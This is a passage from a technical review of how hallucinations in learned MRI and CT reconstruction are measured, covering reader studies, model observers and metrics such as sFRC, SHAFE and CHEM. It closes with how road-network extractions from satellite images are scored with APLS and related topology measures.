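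Muckley and colleagues measured the radiologists' agreement with Kendall's coefficient of concordance, $W$, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). For six radiologists ranking three entries without ties,

$$W=\frac{1}{72}\sum_{i=1}^{3}(R_i-12)^2$$

where $R_i$ is the sum of the six ranks that entry $i$ received. If everyone chooses the same order, the sums are 6, 12 and 18, and $W$ is 1. If everyone picks the same winner but they split evenly over the other two, the sums are 6, 15 and 15, and $W$ is 0.75.

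The average $W$ over the six cases was 0.457 in the fourfold track, 0.386 in the eightfold track and 0.781 in the Transfer track. Muckley and colleagues attribute the two low values mainly to the entries that were nearly tied in SSIM. That can't be the whole explanation, because $W$ is at least 0.75 whenever all the radiologists put the same entry alone in first place. The low averages mean that they did not do so in at least three cases in each of these two tracks. Some radiologists said that they could hardly tell the fourfold images apart, so part of the disagreement may be due to how similar the images were.

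A team called HungryGrads lost about 0.3 in SSIM because its images showed the air around the head as almost black, while the reference images contained noise there. When the organisers later recalculated the scores without the background, the team's score rose sharply, but not enough to make it a finalist.

Images with high SSIM, meanwhile, contained anatomy that the patients did not have:

- In the fourfold track, two finalists drew a few false vessels between an area where the magnetic field was distorted and the wall of one of the brain's fluid-filled chambers. One of these finalists also produced a false vessel in another patient, possibly because of surgical staples.
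- An eightfold reconstruction showed a bright line that looked like a cleft filled with cerebrospinal fluid, and it blurred the edge of a tumour.
- In the Transfer track, one entry added what looked like a sulcus (a groove in the brain's surface) or a large vessel.

Some networks also turned an abnormality into something resembling normal anatomy. This may be the more dangerous error, since a radiologist would have no reason to look again. Several radiologists said that none of the eightfold or Transfer images they saw would be acceptable in practice. The organisers knew of no automated way to count such errors at the time. In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) deliberately provoked false lines and found that PSNR and SSIM could not reliably identify the affected images.

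The 2020 networks are a poor guide to how often current ones produce false vessels. The organisers' baseline was a version of E2EVarNet, the older network that radiologists rated far below a newer one in the study by Shang and colleagues.

### Fast scans that radiologists accepted

Fast brain scans have shown encouraging results in emergency departments, where patients benefit most from a short scan. *Clinical Evaluation of a 2-Minute Ultrafast Brain MR Protocol* (2024) compared two scans in each of 66 patients: a normal one, which took 10 minutes on average, and a 2.1-minute one reconstructed with the help of machine learning. Two neuroradiologists, who did not know which protocol they were reading, reached the same main diagnosis from both scans in 65 of the 66 patients. They found more noise and distortion in the fast images but fewer motion artifacts, and rated overall diagnostic quality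 as similar. Because emergency patients often can't lie still for ten minutes, the faster scan may sometimes be more reliable.

The exception was a tiny spot on the normal diffusion-weighted scan that might have been a recent infarct. It was less visible on the fast scan. Mai and colleagues describe the case in their review as the one direct clinical observation of the failure they examine. But the network may not have been responsible. The fast scan's slices were 5 mm thick instead of 4 mm and were not in exactly the same positions. The spot was smaller than the thickness of a slice, so its signal was mixed with that of the surrounding healthy tissue. The original researchers attributed the reduced visibility to a combination of slice position and image quality.

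With 66 patients, the result is still compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 8%. The 98.5% agreement also covers all main diagnoses. Patients without small lesions count toward it even if the fast protocol would have hidden such a lesion, so it is weak evidence about small lesions. The researchers themselves left open how sensitive the protocol is to small findings.

Researchers can isolate the effect of reconstruction by discarding part of the data from a complete scan and reconstructing an image from the rest, so that both images come from the same measurements. *Accelerating Stroke MRI with Diffusion Probabilistic Models through Large-Scale Pre-training* (2026) reports such a test at twofold acceleration. One neuroradiologist reviewed images of 80 people and rated the accelerated versions higher for overall quality, 4.8 against 4.5. A second reviewed images of 21 people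 and rated the accelerated versions lower, 4.0 against 4.4, although this difference was not statistically significant. These ratings suggest that using half the data did little visible harm, but they don't establish whether the two sets of images would lead to the same diagnoses.

### Ratings, diagnoses and model observers

Shang and colleagues asked readers to rate the images rather than make decisions based on them. On their scale, a 5 meant sharp structures and no detectable artifacts, and a 3 meant that the anatomy was recognisable but fine details were degraded. They also distinguished images good enough for a definitive diagnosis from those good enough only for finding major lesions. Such ratings capture visible blurring and aliasing. But if a network replaces a lesion with convincing healthy tissue, a reader who sees only the reconstruction has no reason to give it a lower score.

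A diagnostic task can reveal the error. Readers decide whether each image contains a lesion, and the researchers compare their answers with what was there. This gives the number of missed and invented lesions, which PSNR does not measure. The truth has to be established from something other than the images under test, such as a later scan or a biopsy. In 16 of the 57 reader studies, Mai and colleagues found a high risk of bias in how the truth was established, for example because the comparison images were used to define it.

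Human readers are also expensive and inconsistent. *Evaluation of Machine Learning Reconstruction Techniques for Accelerated Brain MRI Scans* used metrics to assess 408 image sets but human reviewers for only 36. In a study by Tang and colleagues, included in the review by Mai and colleagues, radiologists compared artificially degraded images. They agreed with one another about 70% of the time when ranking the images, but only 25% of the time when scoring each one on a scale.

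A model observer is a computer program that performs the diagnostic task in place of a person. Researchers create many images with and without a known lesion, and the program scores each image for how likely it is to contain one. They usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), the probability that the program scores a random image with a lesion higher than a random image without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The program can score thousands of images at every acceleration, more than any radiologist would read.

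The best possible program is called the ideal observer. For measurements $g$, it calculates

$$\Lambda(g)=\frac{p(g\mid\text{lesion})}{p(g\mid\text{no lesion})}$$

the probability of these measurements if there is a lesion, divided by their probability if there is none. It can do this with the raw k-space data, before any reconstruction. Its AUC is then an upper limit for anyone who reads a reconstructed image, because reconstruction can't add information about the patient that was missing from the measurements. If a lesion lies entirely in the null space, the ratio is always 1, and even the ideal observer can only guess.

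Li, Kc and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Task-based Performance Bounds for Accelerated MRI Image Reconstruction Methods*, trained a network to approximate this observer. They placed small bright spots at random positions in the white matter of simulated brain slices. They reconstructed the slices either with a U-Net, a common type of network, or by combining the images from the scanner's coils. At fourfold acceleration, SSIM was 0.970 for the U-Net's images and 0.676 for the combined coil images, yet the observer detected the spots no better in the U-Net's images. In the paper's examples, the spot disappeared from the U-Net's image at fourfold acceleration and above, although the U-Net's SSIM was still 0.954 at twelvefold acceleration. Their calculated limit for the raw data is only an estimate, because a trained network may miss information that a true ideal observer would use.

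In a study at the US Food and Drug Administration, *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used a task that resembles the broken road. They inserted either a short line or two separate dots into simulated brains, and an observer had to tell which was present. They trained a model observer to perform about as well as people, then compared it with four trained readers who were not physicians. The table gives the share of correct answers for marks 5 to 8 mm long.

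| Acceleration | Reconstruction | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | Human readers | Model observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | Without a network | 28.4 | 0.678 | 91% | 95% |
| 4.9 | U-Net | 33.9 | 0.818 | 95% | 98% |
| 16.4 | Without a network | 26.6 | 0.594 | 89% | 95% |
| 16.4 | U-Net | 33.5 | 0.808 | 96% | 96% |

The marks were almost twice as bright at the higher acceleration, so the answers in the upper and lower halves of the table cannot be compared. Within each half, the U-Net raised PSNR by 5 to 7 dB, while the model observer's score rose by only 1 to 3 percentage points.

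The losses appeared in the smallest marks. At 4.9-fold acceleration, the model observer's AUC for 4 mm marks was about 25% lower with the U-Net's images than with fully measured ones. At 16.4-fold acceleration it was about 40% lower, although the U-Net's PSNR fell by only 0.4 dB from 4.9-fold. In one example at the higher acceleration, the U-Net turned a continuous line into something like two dots. This image still had a higher PSNR and SSIM than the one made without a network, in which the line was unbroken.

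Yu and colleagues conclude that PSNR conflicts with performance on the diagnostic task at 16.4-fold acceleration, where the model observer did no better with the U-Net than with the simple method for most mark lengths. The human readers in their study, however, got 96% right with the U-Net and 89% without it, so the reconstruction with the higher PSNR was also more useful to them. The human test did not include the 4 mm marks, which produced the largest losses. The evidence that acceleration loses small details is therefore stronger than the evidence that PSNR ranks the two reconstruction methods wrongly.

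Both simulations used a simple U-Net and artificial marks, so their numbers do not apply to current commercial products. They also show that the review's count of zero model observers does not cover the whole field. Both appeared before Mai and colleagues searched the databases, but the search terms did not include model-observer vocabulary. A model observer's result applies only to its own task, so a program trained to tell lines from dots will not detect an invented sulcus elsewhere in the image.

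Testing real strokes in this way would require raw k-space data from patients whose fresh lesions doctors have independently confirmed. Mai and colleagues found that the 263 studies used eleven public datasets, none compiled for acute stroke or bleeding in the brain. An additional set of labels for the fastMRI scans marks lacunar infarcts in 32 people, but does not distinguish fresh infarcts from old ones or cover diffusion-weighted images. Public collections of stroke scans contain finished images without the k-space data. Commercial scanners usually do not export these data either, so outside researchers cannot rerun the reconstruction of a patient's scan to check whether a lesion disappeared.

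## Tests that look for invented or missing structure

Unlike a model observer, some tests check the whole reconstruction for any kind of difference from the reference image. They score each location separately or give the worst locations the most weight, so averaging is less likely to hide a small error. Researchers developed the tests below for reconstruction, not segmentation.

### Plausible errors

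*Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as an error that looks plausible to the person or program using the output. All five authors work at the medical device center of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). By their definition, an obvious error is not a hallucination, however serious. Radiologists easily recognise the streaks in a CT image taken from too few angles, and they can switch off a conventional filter if they think it has smoothed away a lesion. But a false loop of bowel looks like real anatomy, so the image gives them no reason to suspect an error. A network could therefore make fewer serious errors than an older method and still harm more patients, because doctors would catch fewer of those errors.

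Granstedt and colleagues call a hallucination impactful if it harms performance on the task and benign if it does not. A gap in a mapped road is benign for estimating how much land the roads cover, but impactful for planning a route. A benign error can become impactful when someone uses the same image for another purpose. Plausibility also depends on the user. A person might doubt a map on which a bridge stops halfway across a river, but route-planning software would accept it.

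Such errors have appeared in patients' scans. Granstedt and colleagues cite a clinical report of a network that inserted a false cartilage delamination, in which cartilage appears to separate from the tissue beneath it, into a joint scan. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues, 2026), also from the FDA, warns that AI can widen the gap between how good an image looks and how much information it contains.

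### Comparing patches at each level of detail

Kc and colleagues developed scanning Fourier ring correlation (sFRC), which compares a reconstruction with a reference image in four steps:

1. Cut both images into patches at the same positions. Kc and colleagues mostly used patches of 64 by 64 pixels for CT and 48 by 48 for MRI.
2. Split each patch into its spatial frequencies and group these into rings, from coarse detail to fine. For each ring, calculate how well the two patches agree.
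3. Find the frequency $x_c$ at which the agreement falls to a set level, 0.5 for CT and 0.75 for MRI.
4. Flag the patch if $x_c$ is no higher than a second threshold, $x_h$. The patches then agree only in their coarse detail.

The agreement in ring $q$ is

$$\mathrm{FRC}(q)=\frac{\sum_{k\in q}\hat f_1(k)\,\hat f_2^*(k)}{\sqrt{\sum_{k\in q}|\hat f_1(k)|^2\;\sum_{k\in q}|\hat f_2(k)|^2}}$$

where $\hat f_1$ and $\hat f_2$ are the Fourier transforms of the two patches and the star marks the complex conjugate. Identical patches give 1 in every ring.

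Kc and colleagues used known errors to set the threshold $x_h$. For CT, they marked false plaques, dents and distortions in five images, raised the threshold until sFRC flagged nearly all of them, then lowered it slightly to a value that still flagged all three types. For MRI, they set the threshold by matching the flagged patches in one image to a null-space map made with the method of Bhadra and colleagues. Both thresholds were about a third of the highest frequency the pixels can represent.

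The table shows results for one patient's CT slices (12,032 patches) and four children's brain scans (196 patches). The rates may not be typical, because the CT networks were trained on smoother images than these and the MRI network was trained on adult scans.

| Task | Method | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | Patches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT, sharpened fourfold | Bicubic interpolation, without a network | 32.9 | 0.818 | 39.0% |
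| CT, sharpened fourfold | SRGAN, a network with a GAN loss | 33.7 | 0.860 | 6.5% |
| CT, sharpened fourfold | SR-WGAN, a more advanced version | 36.1 | 0.878 | 7.5% |
| MRI, full measurements | Without a network | 30.5 | 0.96 | 1.0% |
| MRI, half the measurements | Without a network | 29.2 | 0.95 | 11.2% |
| MRI, a third of the measurements | Without a network | 27.7 | 0.92 | 30.6% |
| MRI, a third of the measurements | U-Net | 28.2 | 0.93 | 21.9% |
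| MRI, a third of the measurements | Total variation, a classical method | 28.1 | 0.93 | 21.4% |

These percentages are not detection or false-alarm rates, which Kc and colleagues did not calculate because experts would have had to label every patch. A medical officer helped them review the flagged MRI patches, and they found some kind of anomaly in the great majority. In one flagged CT patch, SRGAN had given fat the brightness of air. Radiologists look for even small amounts of air where there should be none, so this error could lead to a misdiagnosis.

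In the published examples, sFRC missed several false bowel structures in one CT slice but flagged the same regions in neighbouring slices. In one MRI scan, both sFRC and the null-space map missed an area with distorted folds. The examples also include at least one apparent false alarm.

sFRC flagged 39% of the patches produced by bicubic interpolation, even though this method only blurs the image. The blur is visible, so few of these patches would count as hallucinations under Granstedt and colleagues' definition. Kc and colleagues similarly advise against using sFRC for conventional artifacts, because it flags most of the image. A high rate of flagged patches shows that medium-scale detail is wrong or missing, and someone has to look at the patches to find out which.

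Kc and colleagues conclude that PSNR and SSIM are inconsistent with the hallucinations they found, but the evidence in the table is mixed. For MRI, PSNR and sFRC rank the five methods in the same order, apart from two that are nearly tied. The two metrics disagree most clearly on the CT networks, where SR-WGAN has the higher PSNR but more flagged patches. Kc and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms could explain the additional flags. The stronger argument for sFRC is that it marks which parts of an image to check, which a single PSNR value cannot do.

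sFRC's results also depend heavily on its settings. A third test used a CT image that a network called PAIL had reconstructed from only 36 viewing angles. sFRC flagged nothing with the threshold from the first CT test, but it flagged several regions with smaller patches and a threshold at about half the finest frequency. Comparison with the reference confirmed false dark bands, a smoothed bowel wall and lost boundaries between muscles.

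sFRC can miss a broken connection entirely. Suppose the 4-pixel-wide road from the earlier example crosses a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and has a gap 4 pixels long, but is otherwise perfect. At a third of the finest frequency, the agreement is still about 0.93. It drops below 0.5 only near half the finest frequency, so sFRC with the CT settings would pass the patch. It would pass even if half of the road were missing, since the agreement at a third would still be about 0.7. Real patches contain other detail, and further errors might push them below the threshold.

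A faded branch is even harder to detect with sFRC. The formula divides by the strength of both patches, so a lone branch on a flat background gives an agreement of 1 in every ring, even if the network reconstructs it at 30% of its true brightness. A segmentation threshold of 0.5 would then remove the branch from a patch with a perfect sFRC score.

### Errors made to order

Measuring how many hallucinations a test catches requires images whose errors are known. Experts do not label such errors reliably. Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGen*, asked two experts to mark hallucinated patches in 50 images. Cohen's kappa for their agreement was only 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

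Kim and colleagues therefore built HalluGen, which produces errors at known places. It uses a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an image in many small steps. Normally, each step also brings the image closer to matching the measurements. HalluGen changes this process in one to three small patches to create intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the measurements, and extrinsic hallucinations, which fit the measurements but differ from the true image, as changes in the null space do.

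The researchers applied HalluGen to 1,450 MRI slices of healthy adults' brains, degraded to resemble scans from a cheap, weak scanner. They made three reconstructions of each slice, one ordinary, one with intrinsic errors and one with extrinsic errors, for a total of 4,350 images.

They checked that the errors were real by segmenting the tissue inside the altered patches. The overlap between the segmented tissue and the true tissue (shared area divided by combined area) fell from 0.86 to 0.36. To check that the errors were plausible, they mixed altered images with ordinary reconstructions and asked two experts to tell them apart. The experts were right 50.5% of the time, about as often as by guessing, so the altered images looked as real as other reconstructions by a diffusion model. The experts did not compare them with real scans.

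Kim and colleagues then tested how well various metrics separated images with and without hallucinations. They also proposed their own metric, SHAFE. It blurs both images slightly, passes them through a pretrained image network, and calculates a distance $\delta_i$ between the network's descriptions of each pair of patches. The score is a weighted average:

$$\mathrm{SHAFE}=\sum_i w_i\,\delta_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{\delta_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\delta_j/\tau}}$$

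A small $\tau$ gives nearly all the weight to the worst patches. Suppose 99 patches have a distance of 0.01 and one has 0.11. The bad patch raises the ordinary average only from 0.010 to 0.011, but with $\tau=0.01$ it raises SHAFE from 0.01 to about 0.11. In a test on 300 images, this weighting alone raised the AUC from 0.52 to 0.64, and adding the blur raised it to 0.78.

The table gives the AUC for each metric, where 0.5 is guessing. The last column covers 300 outputs of three existing super-resolution networks.

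| Metric | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Real outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| SSIM | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| SHAFE with ResNet50 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| SHAFE with MedSAM | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| SHAFE with DINOv3 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

PSNR did little better than guessing, and SSIM tended to be slightly higher for images with extrinsic errors than for sound ones. All three versions of SHAFE did much better on the artificial errors. On these, the version with MedSAM missed 32% of the hallucinated images and wrongly flagged 14% of the sound ones, compared with 62% and 28% for PSNR. On real outputs, however, the version with ResNet50 was no better than PSNR. Kim and colleagues labelled the real outputs by hand, so the results on them again depend on human judgement, although judging whether an image contains an error is easier than locating the error exactly.

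Kim and colleagues observed that intrinsic errors mostly distorted the shape or size of existing structures, while extrinsic errors tended to add new structures, which changed the topology. If this holds generally, the errors most likely to alter connections are also harder to detect. The dataset is not enough to confirm this, because HalluGen cannot produce a specific topological error on request and the labels mark only where an error is. HalluGen also worked on photographs of industrial parts, where it removed legs from transistors. A test set for broken connections would need errors like these, with labels for what is missing or wrongly joined.

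### Errors beyond a network's usual margin

Li and colleagues' Conformal Hallucination Estimation Metric (CHEM) examines small patterns instead of square patches. It represents an image as a sum of either wavelets, which are short wave-like patterns of different sizes and positions, or shearlets, which are elongated and suit edges better. A coefficient gives each pattern's strength in the image.

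Li and colleagues first run the network on calibration images whose true versions they know. For each coefficient, they set a margin $R_j$ wide enough to contain the true value 99% of the time. On test images, only the part of an error beyond this margin counts:

$$H_j=\min\bigl\{\max(|\hat y_j-y_j|-R_j,\;0),\;1\bigr\}$$

Here $\hat y_j$ is the coefficient in the reconstruction and $y_j$ is the true coefficient. If $\hat y_j$ is 0.8, $y_j$ is 0.1 and the margin is 0.3, then $H_j$ is 0.4. CHEM averages these values over all coefficients and test images, and a map of the largest values shows where the network is most at risk of error.

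Because the margin reflects the network's usual errors, frequent mistakes can go uncounted. If a network regularly loses thin branches, the margin for the affected coefficients may grow to 0.7, and the error in the example then counts as 0. A low CHEM score means that a network makes few errors larger than its usual ones, so comparing networks requires a measure of total error as well as CHEM.

Li and colleagues prove that CHEM's chance of missing an artifact falls exponentially as the artifact gets stronger, provided that the artifact is concentrated in a few coefficients and the remaining errors behave like noise. They tested CHEM on 2,232 galaxy images and 50 patches from photographs, but not on medical scans. When they trained a U-Net on galaxy images, its CHEM score eventually began to rise even though its training loss kept falling. For the photographs, they calibrated on only 200 patches,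 so one of the two largest errors determined each 99% margin.

The evaluation of CHEM had no images with labelled hallucinations, so it compared CHEM's maps with null-space maps and with maps of pixel-wise uncertainty. In one galaxy image, the top 1% of pixels in the CHEM map and the top 1% in the null-space map shared only 3 to 5% of their combined area, depending on the wavelet. That is 6 to 11 times the overlap expected by chance, but most of the pixels selected from one map were not selected from the other. CHEM's map concentrated on about 2% of the image, the null-space map on 46%, and the uncertainty map on 98%. A concentrated map is easier for a person to check, but the comparison does not establish that CHEM's map marks real hallucinations.

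In one sharpened photograph, CHEM marked a false blob and a black line whose path the network had changed, so it can respond to errors in thin structures. But its scores for a bent line and a broken line differ only in magnitude, and the bent line may well score higher.

### Checking without a reference image

Buğday and colleagues tested whether a second reconstruction, made by a classical method, could replace the missing reference image. They made slight changes to raw MRI data, chosen to make a network add a short line that was not there. Simple reconstructions from the original and altered data looked the same, and the PSNR between them averaged 50 to 62 dB. They tested a U-Net on knee and brain scans and E2EVarNet on multi-coil knee and brain scans.

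Each network's output for the unaltered data served as the reference for measuring errors. For brain scans, the average SSIM between this reference and the output for the altered data was 0.68 for the U-Net and 0.98 for E2EVarNet. The U-Net's low score reflects damage well beyond the inserted line, including what looked like false folds in the brain.

Buğday and colleagues then compared each network output with a total-variation reconstruction of the same data, which a hospital could also do. They calculated PSNR, SSIM and the normalised root-mean-square error (NRMSE), which is the root-mean-square error relative to the strength of the comparison image. For all three, the values for altered and unaltered scans overlapped almost completely, except for an unusual cluster of low SSIM values for the U-Net on brain scans. This cluster did not appear with the other network or on knee scans. The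 values probably overlap because the network and total-variation methods produce different images even from sound data, and this difference hides the additional error.

Buğday and colleagues searched for a harmful change to each scan, so their experiment does not show how often such errors occur in hospitals. They suggest ordinary noise could have the same effect, but did not test this. They also judged by eye which distortions looked like anatomy and did not run a study with radiologists.

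They chose not to train a network to detect the affected scans, since an attacker could learn to evade it. That concern matters less for accidental errors. Kim and colleagues trained such a detector on HalluGen's images. It receives the measurements and the reconstruction, but no reference. Its AUC was 0.91 for intrinsic errors, 0.77 for extrinsic ones and 0.73 for real network outputs. The lower value for extrinsic errors is expected, because the measurements do not contradict them. The first two values may be too high, because Kim and colleagues write that they trained on all 4,350 images, but also that they held out 702 for testing.

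The table compares what each test needs and produces.

| Test | Reference image | Use on a new patient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| sFRC | Required | No | Boxes around suspicious patches |
| SHAFE | Required | No | A score and a heat map |
| CHEM | Required for the score | Margins only | A score and a map of risky features |
| Comparison with a classical reconstruction | Not required | Possible, but failed to separate altered scans from sound ones | A score |
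| Detector trained on HalluGen | Not required | Possible, with frequent errors | Yes or no for the whole image |

These results do not show whether two places are connected. To find a broken vessel, someone would have to inspect the flagged region, or segment it in both images and compare the connected components. If the test does not flag the region, as with the road gap above, no one makes this second check.

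The FDA includes sFRC in its *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices*, although Kc and colleagues state that their paper does not represent the agency's policy. Granstedt and colleagues prefer to measure how well people or programs perform a medical task with the reconstructed images. They note that doctors often use one image for several tasks, and a network can improve performance on one task while worsening it on another. They also review methods for reducing hallucinations, such as forcing the output to agree with the measurements or adding noise during training, and conclude that none prevents them. They think a network can still be useful if it improves on current care.

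## Road maps: missing links and lost routes

A simple way to check whether two places on a road map are connected is to look for a route between them. Computers find routes quickly, so researchers can compare thousands of routes on a predicted map with the same routes on the true one.

Most of the evidence on road maps concerns segmentation, although many papers describe the task as "reconstructing" a road network. The neural network receives a complete satellite or aerial image and labels the road pixels, but it has to infer them where trees and shadows hide the road. Lane maps that a car builds from its own sensors are closer to learned reconstruction, because the sensors cover only part of the scene.

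### From satellite image to route

Van Etten, Lindenbaum and Bacastow (2018), in *SpaceNet*, describe a public collection of satellite images with hand-drawn labels. The labels cover about 8,700 km of road in Las Vegas, Paris, Shanghai and Khartoum, and each pixel is 30 cm wide. Van Etten (2019), in *City-Scale Road Extraction from Satellite Imagery v2*, turns such images into a network for route planning in six steps:

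1. Label the road pixels with a neural network trained on strips 4 m wide along the true centerlines.
2. Smooth the mask, fill small holes and delete specks of less than 30 square metres.
3. Thin the mask to its centerline.
4. Turn the centerline into a graph. Junctions and road ends become nodes, and the stretches of road between them become edges with a length.
5. Join a loose end to the nearest unconnected node if it is less than 6 m away, and delete isolated pieces of road with a total length under 80 m.
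6. Estimate a speed for each edge, which gives its travel time.

A route planner can then search the graph with Dijkstra's algorithm, which spreads outward from the start and always extends the shortest route found so far.

A gap 4 pixels long, like the one in the earlier calculation, would measure only 1.2 m here, and step 5 would usually repair it. But a tree that hides 10 m of road leaves a lasting break. The planner can find a detour if the road is part of a loop, but it finds no route if the road is the only bridge over a river. Step 5 can also make the damage worse. It deletes isolated pieces shorter than 80 m, so if a break cuts off a 70 m cul-de-sac, it deletes the whole street.

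The same step can create false links, for instance between two streets that end on opposite sides of a wall. Overpasses are another likely source, because a flat mask looks the same at an overpass as at a junction. SpaceNet's labels leave two roads unconnected where one passes over the other, but thinning the mask produces a junction there, and a route planner could direct a driver to turn off a bridge onto the motorway below.

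Pixel scores do little to reveal either error. Van Etten and colleagues illustrate this with two faulty masks of the same streets. The mask with roads of the wrong width but no breaks gets an F1 score of 0.82, while the one with the right widths but a gap gets 0.95. (For two masks, F1 is the same as Dice.) A relaxed F1, which accepts errors of up to 3 pixels, nearly removes the penalty for width, but the mask with the gap still scores higher, at 0.96 against 0.94.

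### Average path length similarity

Van Etten and colleagues therefore scored road maps by their routes. Average path length similarity (APLS) compares the shortest route between two nodes of the true map with the shortest route between the matching points of the predicted map:

$$C=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i,\qquad e_i=\min\left(\frac{|m_i-t_i|}{t_i},\ 1\right)$$

Here $t_i$ is the length of route $i$ on the true map, $m_i$ is the length of the matching route on the predicted map, and $N$ is the number of routes. If the predicted map has no such route, $e_i$ is 1. The nodes are junctions, road ends and extra points every 50 m along the roads. A node has a match only if a predicted road passes within 4 m of it.

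In SpaceNet's example, the shortest route between two nodes is 948 m. After the researchers removed 30 edges from the map, the shortest remaining route was 1,027 m. This pair adds 79/948, or 0.083, to the sum. Most of the 1,720 routes on this map kept their length, a few disappeared, and the score was 0.81.

So far the formula checks only whether the true routes exist on the predicted map, so a false road that shortens none of them would not lower the score. APLS therefore repeats the calculation in the other direction, from the predicted map to the true one, and takes the harmonic mean of the two results, $2C_1C_2/(C_1+C_2)$, which is low if either of them is low.

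Suppose two districts have 10 nodes each and a single road joins them. The 20 nodes form 190 pairs, 100 of which have one node in each district. If the predicted map loses the joining road, those 100 routes disappear. The score from truth to prediction is $1-100/190$, or 0.47. In the other direction, every route on the predicted map also exists on the true one, so the score is 1. The harmonic mean is 0.64. If the missing stretch is 10 m long and the districts have 5 km of road, Dice is still 0.999.

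The table compares this error with three others in similar districts.

| Error | Truth to prediction | Prediction to truth | APLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only joining road is missing | 0.47 | 1 | 0.64 |
| A false road joins two unconnected districts | 1 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| The joining road is missing, but a second one makes all 100 trips 20% longer | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| A dead end with one node is missing | 0.90 | 1 | 0.95 |

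Under APLS, a missing link lowers the score more when more routes depend on it, an effect that pixel scores cannot reproduce. But APLS weights every pair of nodes equally, whether or not anyone travels between them. It also caps each relative difference in path length at 1, so a detour that doubles the length of a trip lowers the score as much as having no route at all.

The 2018 SpaceNet competition ranked entries by APLS. The organisers' program scored 0.49 and the winner 0.666, with the next two entries less than 0.001 behind. All the top teams labelled pixels first and then extracted a graph. The published examples include a map of Las Vegas with a break at a road divider and one of Khartoum without several dirt roads.

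These scores also depend on the reference map. A correct road counts as false if the map lacks it. Van Etten (2019), in *City-scale Road Extraction from Satellite Imagery*, compared SpaceNet's labels with OpenStreetMap's, which are drawn by volunteers and omit a clearly visible road in Khartoum. A network trained and tested on SpaceNet labels reached an APLS of 0.75, while no combination that involved OpenStreetMap labels exceeded 0.47. Van Etten thinks this is partly because SpaceNet's labellers followed more uniform rules.

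### Neighbourhoods and duplicated roads

An older score, TOPO (short for map topology), compares small neighbourhoods instead of whole routes. It picks starting points on the true map, finds the nearest points on the predicted map, and follows the roads outward from both for about 300 m. A place reached on one map counts as matched if the other map's roads reach a place close by. Precision is the share of predicted places that are matched, recall is the share of true places that are matched, and the final score is their F1.

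TOPO measures whether junctions and nearby streets are correct, but not whether a long trip is possible. In the two-district example, the lost link would lower the score only for starting points within about 300 m of it, however many routes used it. TOPO and APLS can therefore rank maps differently. Van Etten tested an extraction program on 608 square kilometres of the four SpaceNet cities. Khartoum and Paris both had an APLS of 0.64, but their TOPO scores were 0.54 and 0.44. In one small test tile, APLS was 0.97 and the pixel-based F1 was 0.81, the reverse of the broken mask with a high F1.

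Citraro, Koziński and Fua (2019), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Road Network Reconstructions*, found a flaw in both APLS and TOPO. APLS matches each route independently, so several true roads can match the same predicted one. If the network draws only one carriageway of a divided highway, routes along either carriageway match that line and have almost the right length, so the missing carriageway barely lowers the score. The opposite error, predicting two roads where only one exists, is just as hard to detect. TOPO has the same problem. Its starting points also all lie on the true map, so false roads far from any real one don't affect the score.

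How much this matters in practice probably depends on the matching distance. Two carriageways 15 m apart cannot both match one line under SpaceNet's 4 m limit, but they can if the limit is loose enough.

The proposed remedy is to use each stretch of road only once. Citraro and colleagues sample a path from one map, match it to the other, and delete the matched edges from both before they sample the next path. A duplicate road then finds nothing left to match. Each path gets the probability that two random points on it lie on the same unbroken piece:

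$$P=\frac{\sum_s l(s)^2}{l^2}$$

where $l$ is the length of the path and $l(s)$ the length of each piece. A 1 km road with a break in the middle scores $0.5^2+0.5^2=0.5$. If the break is 100 m from one end, the score is $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$. The average over true paths serves as recall and the average over predicted paths as precision. This method has a drawback of its own. Since each edge counts once, losing the only bridge between two districts costs little more than losing a link of the same length elsewhere.

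Citraro and colleagues also designed a one-to-one version of the neighbourhood score and a new score for junctions. They then took accurate maps and added known errors, such as breaks, false links, doubled roads and displaced roads. Each existing score failed to respond to at least one type of error, while the three new scores responded to every type.

The ranking of real methods also depended on the score. On RoadTracer, a set of city maps, Seg-Path had the highest APLS of five methods (0.693) and RCNNUNet had the fourth highest (0.486). All three new scores put RCNNUNet first. Citraro and colleagues regard this agreement as evidence that the new scores are reliable, but RCNNUNet led by only 0.004 on the junction score and 0.001 on the neighbourhood score. Two of the three scores also share the one-to-one rule, so some agreement is expected. Citraro and colleagues aim to predict how much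 manual correction a map needs, but they did not measure how long corrections took.

The older scores remain in use. *Towards Satellite Image Road Graph Extraction* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports F1 and APLS for several recent methods, and the two scores again rank them differently. On SpaceNet images, RNGDet++ had a higher F1 than SAM-Road (82.5% versus 80.5%) but a lower APLS (67.7% versus 71.6%). A developer who chose between them by F1 would get the map with worse routes.

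Yin and colleagues also address roads hidden by trees. Their network checks whether the line between two points continues as road on both sides, and uses this as evidence that the points are connected. This inference is sensible on a straight, tree-lined street, but where two streets face each other across a railway line, it would favour a crossing that may not exist.

### Training networks to keep roads connected

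APLS cannot serve directly as a loss, because an edge is either present or absent. Researchers have therefore looked for related quantities that change smoothly.

Oner and colleagues found that pixel-wise losses produce interrupted roads, so they designed a loss that uses the land on either side of the road. A road that crosses an image from left to right separates the land above it from the land below, and a gap in the road connects the two. Their loss penalises this connection.

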